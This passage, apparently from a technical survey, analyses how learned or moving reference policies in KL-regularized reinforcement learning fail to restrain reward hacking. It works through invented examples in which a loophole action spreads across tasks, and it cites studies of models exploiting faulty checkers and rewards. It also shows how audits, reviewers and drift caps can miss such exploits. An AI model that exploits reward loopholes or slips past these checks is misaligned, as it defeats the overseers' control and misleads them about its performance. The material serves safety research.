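Every method described so far penalizes the agent for departing from its reference policy. The penalty measures different things depending on how designers obtain the reference. The table compares the cases, with a fixed trusted policy in the first row.

| Case | What trains the reference | What the reference cannot use | When the reference stops changing | What the penalty then measures |
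|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trusted policy | Nothing | – | Before training | Departure from trusted behaviour |
| Distral | Actions of all the task policies | Which task is running | When the task policies settle | Differences between tasks |
| Mutual-information methods | The agent's own actions | The state | When the agent settles | How much actions depend on the state |
| Default policies with hidden inputs | The agent's own actions | The goal, or whatever else designers hide | When the agent settles | Use of the hidden information |
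| Behaviour priors and skills | Actions from earlier tasks or recordings | Usually the goal | Usually before the new task | Departure from earlier habits |
| TVPO and MDL-C | Trained policies from earlier tasks | The task (TVPO), or details too complex to be worth learning (MDL-C) | During each task, but not between tasks | Neglect of actions the default favours |
| Human habit (policy compression) | A person's own past choices | The situation | Never | Tailoring choices to the situation |
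| Imitated demonstrator | Demonstrations | Nothing in particular | Before training | Departure from the imitator |
| Moving reference models | Recent versions of the policy | Nothing | When the policy settles | Recent change |

If the reference is frozen, the current agent cannot change the standard that the penalty measures it against. Tirumala and colleagues likewise distinguish references that only limit how much the policy changes in each iteration from those that also shape the final solution, which is what they wanted their behaviour priors to do.

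### The ln n limit

When the reference is an average of task policies, the penalty has a ceiling. Suppose n task policies visit a state equally often, and π0 is their average there:

π0(a) = (π1(a) + … + πn(a)) / n.

No term in the sum is negative, so π0(a) is at least πᵢ(a)/n for every task i. The ratio πᵢ(a)/π0(a) is therefore at most n for every action, and its logarithm is at most ln n, so no task policy's KL divergence from the reference in that state can exceed ln n nats. The average divergence across tasks is the mutual information between task and action. It has the same limit, which is 0.69 nats for two tasks, 2.3 for ten and 4.6 for a hundred. The average reaches this limit only if no two tasks ever lead to the same action.

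If some tasks visit the state more often than others, a task that accounts for a share w of the visits incurs a penalty of at most ln(1/w). A task that rarely visits the state can therefore incur a larger penalty, but the average still cannot exceed ln n.

The limit doesn't depend on how extreme the behaviour is. Suppose one robot always parks and another always drives into a lake. Each is 0.69 nats from their average policy, the same as if one always turned left and the other always turned right. The second robot would be 13.8 nats from a trusted policy that drove into the lake once in a million decisions. If both robots always drive into the lake, their divergence from the average is zero, so the penalty is zero whatever its weight.

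The maximum KL divergence over a whole run depends on how much history the reference receives. If two task policies disagree at each of 200 steps and the reference receives only the current state, the total can reach 139 nats. If the reference also receives past actions, it predicts the policies better and so restrains them less, and the total stays at 0.69 nats, as with hidden goals.

These limits assume that the reference fits the average exactly. A reference that lags behind the agents, or is too simple to represent the average, adds a penalty that can apply even to behavior all tasks share. Training the reference tends to reduce this added penalty.

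### A loophole in both tasks

An invented example, calculated from the formula for the optimal policy, shows how quickly the restraint can disappear. Two tasks are equally frequent, and c is 0.5. Action A earns 1 in task 1 only, and action B earns 1 in task 2 only. Action X, a loophole the designers do not want, earns 2 in both tasks. The reference starts with a probability of 0.1% for X and splits the rest evenly between A and B.

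With a fixed reference, the agents take X 1.3% of the time. If the designers instead refit the reference to the average of the two task policies after each round, X takes over:

| Round | X under the reference | X under the task policies | Log-ratio for X (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.3% | 2.55 |
| 2 | 1.3% | 14.5% | 2.42 |
| 3 | 14.5% | 69% | 1.56 |
| 4 | 69% | 97% | 0.34 |
| 5 | 97% | 99.7% | 0.03 |

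Each round multiplies the odds of X against the other two actions by e⁴/((e² + 1)/2), or about 13. The reward and penalty weight are the same in every row. By the end of round 4, each task policy is 6.5 nats from the original reference. Refitting the reference again would reduce the average penalty to 0.011c, which comes from the small remaining difference in how the two tasks use A and B.

A slower reference delays this outcome but does not prevent it. Suppose each update moves the reference 1% of the way to the average of the task policies. After ten updates, the agents still take X less than 4% of the time. That rate passes 50% after about 45 updates and reaches 97% after about 190. If the reference moves a tenth as fast, reaching each of these rates takes about ten times as many updates. The delay can be useful if somebody is looking for the loophole or if training ends early. Otherwise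 the result is the same drift that a moving average produces in language models.

### A loophole in only some tasks

If X earns 2 in task 1 and nothing in task 2, the penalty does not vanish, but it is too small to stop the task 1 policy from exploiting the loophole. The policy takes X 1.3% of the time in the first round, 36% in the third and 94% in the fifth, and eventually settles at 98.6%. Its divergence from the reference is then 0.50 nats, which subtracts 0.25 from its reward, while X earns 1 more than A.

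The use of X also spreads to task 2, where X earns nothing. The task 2 policy takes X about once in 4,000 decisions in the first round, and 15% of the time by the end. It would make some mistakes even without the loophole, because with c = 0.5 the penalty pulls it towards the other task's policy, but it would then take the harmless action A, 12% of the time.

With many tasks, a learned reference can be stricter than a fixed one. Suppose half the tasks reward A and half reward B, and X earns 2 in a fraction f of them and nothing in the rest. When the reference is split evenly between A and B, refitting multiplies a small probability of X by

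(f · e⁴ + 1 − f)/4.19.

This factor is below 1 when f is less than about 6%. A loophole that exists in one task out of a hundred loses almost two thirds of its probability each round and eventually disappears. A fixed reference would leave it at 1.3% in that task indefinitely. If the loophole exists in one task out of ten, its probability at first grows by about half each round.

Averaging over tasks thus reinforces common oddities and removes rare ones. It also removes rare but useful actions, such as the robot's stop at a hazard.

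Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, found a similar pattern with a different cause. They trained a tiny language model on 64 multiplication questions, using an automatic checker that also accepted one wrong answer to each question, and varied how many questions had the same accepted wrong answer. With GRPO, the proportion of rewarded answers that were wrong fell by 10 percentage points when each wrong answer worked on only one question, and rose by 66 points when a single wrong answer worked on all of them. It switched from falling to rising when about 27% of the questions had the same accepted wrong answer.

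The network's shared parameters caused this pattern. Training on a question where a wrong answer was accepted made that answer more likely on other questions, and training on a question where it was rejected made it less likely. The pattern disappeared when every question had its own copy of the network. Whether rarely accepted answers became more or less likely also depended on the learning rate. The experiment is therefore an analogy for learned references, not a test of them, but it shows that training on many tasks can suppress narrow faults and amplify common ones.

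### Reasons to let the reference learn

A learned reference makes behaviour more predictable. An observer who knows the average policy but not the current task needs only I(task; action) more nats to describe each action than one who also knows the task, and the penalty pushes this number down. Designers can also use the reference to flag unusual actions. If the task policies normally stay within 0.69 nats of it, an action with a log-ratio of 7 nats stands out. This check works only until designers refit the reference to the new behaviour, and it cannot detect a fault that was already there when the reference was learned.

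A moving reference can also protect recent progress. Ackermann and colleagues tried keeping the original reference and dividing the penalty weight by the round number, which in theory matches resetting the reference each round. On their summarization task, this did better than a constant weight but worse than resetting. They attribute the advantage of resetting to its keeping the policy near the good solution it found in the previous round.

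Fixed references can also hurt performance. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the dilemma for designers without a competent reference policy. Staying close to a poor one limits how good the agent can become, while lowering the penalty weight lets the agent exploit errors in the reward. In the multiplication experiment, a fixed penalty of weight 0.3 cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1% in the case where each wrong answer worked on only one question. The penalty preserved those wrong answers, which training without it had been removing.

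### A second penalty towards a fixed policy

Designers can keep the learned reference and add a second penalty for departing from a frozen trusted policy τ. Let c be the penalty weight for the learned reference and c_τ the weight for the trusted policy. For a single decision, the objective is

E[r(a)] − c · KL(π‖π0) − c_τ · KL(π‖τ).

*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) derives the exact solution for any number of references. With these two, it is

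π(a) ∝ π0(a)^(1−w) · τ(a)^w · exp(r(a)/(c + c_τ)), where w = c_τ/(c + c_τ).

The two references combine as a weighted geometric mean, so an action with zero probability under τ stays impossible whatever π0 has learned. With equal weights, an action that τ takes once in a million decisions and π0 takes half the time has a probability of about 0.1% under the combined reference.

The direction of the divergence again affects the result. The same paper shows that the reversed divergences, KL(π0‖π) and KL(τ‖π), combine the references as an ordinary average, so the policy would take the action 25% of the time. An earlier approximation uses a harmonic mean, with which the policy would take it only about three times in a million. The paper's stated aim was to draw on the strengths of many language models. It analyses how much preference data such training needs but reports no safety tests.

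The total penalty also has a part that no policy can avoid, which grows as the two references differ more. In the last example it is 0.35 nats. It doesn't affect the choice in a one-step task, but in a task with many steps it would give the agent a reason to avoid states where π0 and τ differ.

In the shared-loophole example, the designers could use a frozen copy of the starting reference as τ. With c still at 0.5 and the learned reference refitted after every round, the second penalty has the following effect:

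| Weight c_τ | Final probability of X |
|---|---|
| 0 | Approaches 100% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% |
| 0.25 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 1.6% |

A weak second penalty therefore provides almost no restraint, and one strong enough to restrain the agent makes it perform worse. With c_τ = 0.5, the agent takes the correct ordinary action 72% of the time, compared with 87% under the fixed reference alone. The fixed reference does better on both restraint and performance because the two tasks share no useful habit for π0 to learn. Using two penalties makes sense only when the tasks share such habits. Even then, the second penalty discourages useful discoveries as strongly as loopholes if the trusted policy rarely takes the actions involved.

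Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator with two references in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*. The fixed reference was the pretrained generator, and the moving one was a slow average of the generator's own weights. In one task, the reward measured how accurately software could read the text in each picture. When the moving reference followed the generator too quickly, the pictures collapsed into plain text on flat backgrounds, which satisfied the reward but left no scene.

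With a slow reference and the second penalty, reading accuracy rose from 59% to 92%, while a separate model's rating of the images stayed at 0.87. An earlier method with a moving reference reached 97% accuracy, but the rating of its images fell to −0.81. The two methods also differ in other ways, but Zhu and colleagues varied the weight of the second penalty alone as well. A larger weight usually gave better-looking images and slower learning.

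They reduced this drawback by multiplying the second penalty by each image's reward. The penalty is then weak for poor images, which need to change, and strong for high-scoring ones, which may be exploiting the reward. They also needed a fixed reference that produced good enough images. The pretrained generator makes better images with guidance, a sampling technique that strengthens the influence of the prompt. Without guidance, the reference would have pulled the new generator towards low-quality images.

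Some practical advice is to keep the reference fixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), on lessons from training language models, describes runs in which the reward rises steadily while scores on separate tests fall, typically between steps 100 and 300, and divergence from the frozen starting model grows without limit. It recommends a stronger penalty or stopping earlier. It considers refreshing the reference every hundred steps or so safe only for algorithms designed around a moving reference, because refreshing weakens the policy's tie to the starting model.

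### A cap on total drift

A cap on the total divergence from a frozen policy limits how far the agent can depart from that policy, however large the reward. Cohen and colleagues apply the cap to the worst case over everything the agent might observe, so it holds even if the environment behaves unexpectedly. The experiment with the silent teacher shows that a cap of 10 or 20 nats can still permit bad behaviour.

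Designers have to measure total divergence from the frozen policy. In the shared-loophole example, a cap of 1 nat per round would never take effect, because no round moves either task policy more than 0.86 nats from its current reference.

A cap loose enough to allow useful departures from the reference also leaves room for harmful ones. Without the loophole, an agent that takes the correct action 88% of the time is 0.33 nats from the starting reference. By the event bound, 0.33 nats is also enough to raise the probability of X from 0.1% to about 9%. Over 100 such decisions, the useful behaviour alone needs 33 nats, while 13.8 nats are enough to make a one-in-a-million event certain. A cap can therefore give strong protection only when the useful behaviour is already close to what the trusted policy does.

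### Freezing the reference after an audit

Designers can let the reference learn, test it, and then freeze it before further training. This helps only if the test can establish that q, the reference's accident probability in the event bound, is small. If 3,000 independent runs produce no accident, the designers can be 95% confident that the accident rate is below about one in a thousand. A later agent with a KL budget of 2 nats could still cause an accident in up to 39% of its runs. Three million accident-free runs would lower that limit only to 18%.

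The timing of the freeze also matters. After one refit in the shared-loophole example, the reference takes X 1.3% of the time, and an audit of 100 decisions would have a 27% chance of missing X altogether. If the designers then froze the reference, the agents trained against it would take X 14.5% of the time. If they froze it one refit later, the agents would take X 69% of the time. An audit can also miss behaviour that appears only in situations the auditors did not test.

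Besides the effort of testing, the drawback is that the reference stops learning. It cannot learn behaviors that later tasks share, so the KL term penalizes the agent every time it uses them.

### Fitting the reference only to vetted behaviour

Another option is to remove bad actions from the data before each refit of the reference. Suppose reviewers catch a fraction v of the cases of X and approve everything else. In the shared-loophole example, each round then multiplies the odds of X by 13 · (1 − v) instead of 13. The reviewers must catch more than 92% of the cases for X to decline. If they catch 95%, its odds fall by about a third each round. If they catch 90%, the agents still come to take X more than half the time, but in the eighteenth round instead of the third.

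The larger the error in the reward, the larger the share of cases the reviewers must catch. If X earned 3 instead of 2, they would have to catch about 99%. If they catch every case, X becomes impossible, but strict reviewers may also rule out good actions they do not recognize.

If designers fit the reference only to demonstrations from trusted people, they can avoid reviewing the agent's actions. They then have to either accept the errors of an ordinary imitator or find a practical version of the pessimistic imitator.

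Reviewers with limited time should look first for faults that many tasks share. Li, Pandey and Chen compared two repairs to their checker that removed equal numbers of accepted wrong answers. True accuracy after training was 98.7% when the repair removed the wrong answer that passed on every question, and 90.9% when it removed wrong answers that each passed on only one question. At a learning rate three times higher, the gap was 38 percentage points. The checker's own score was at least 97% after either repair, so it would not have revealed the difference.
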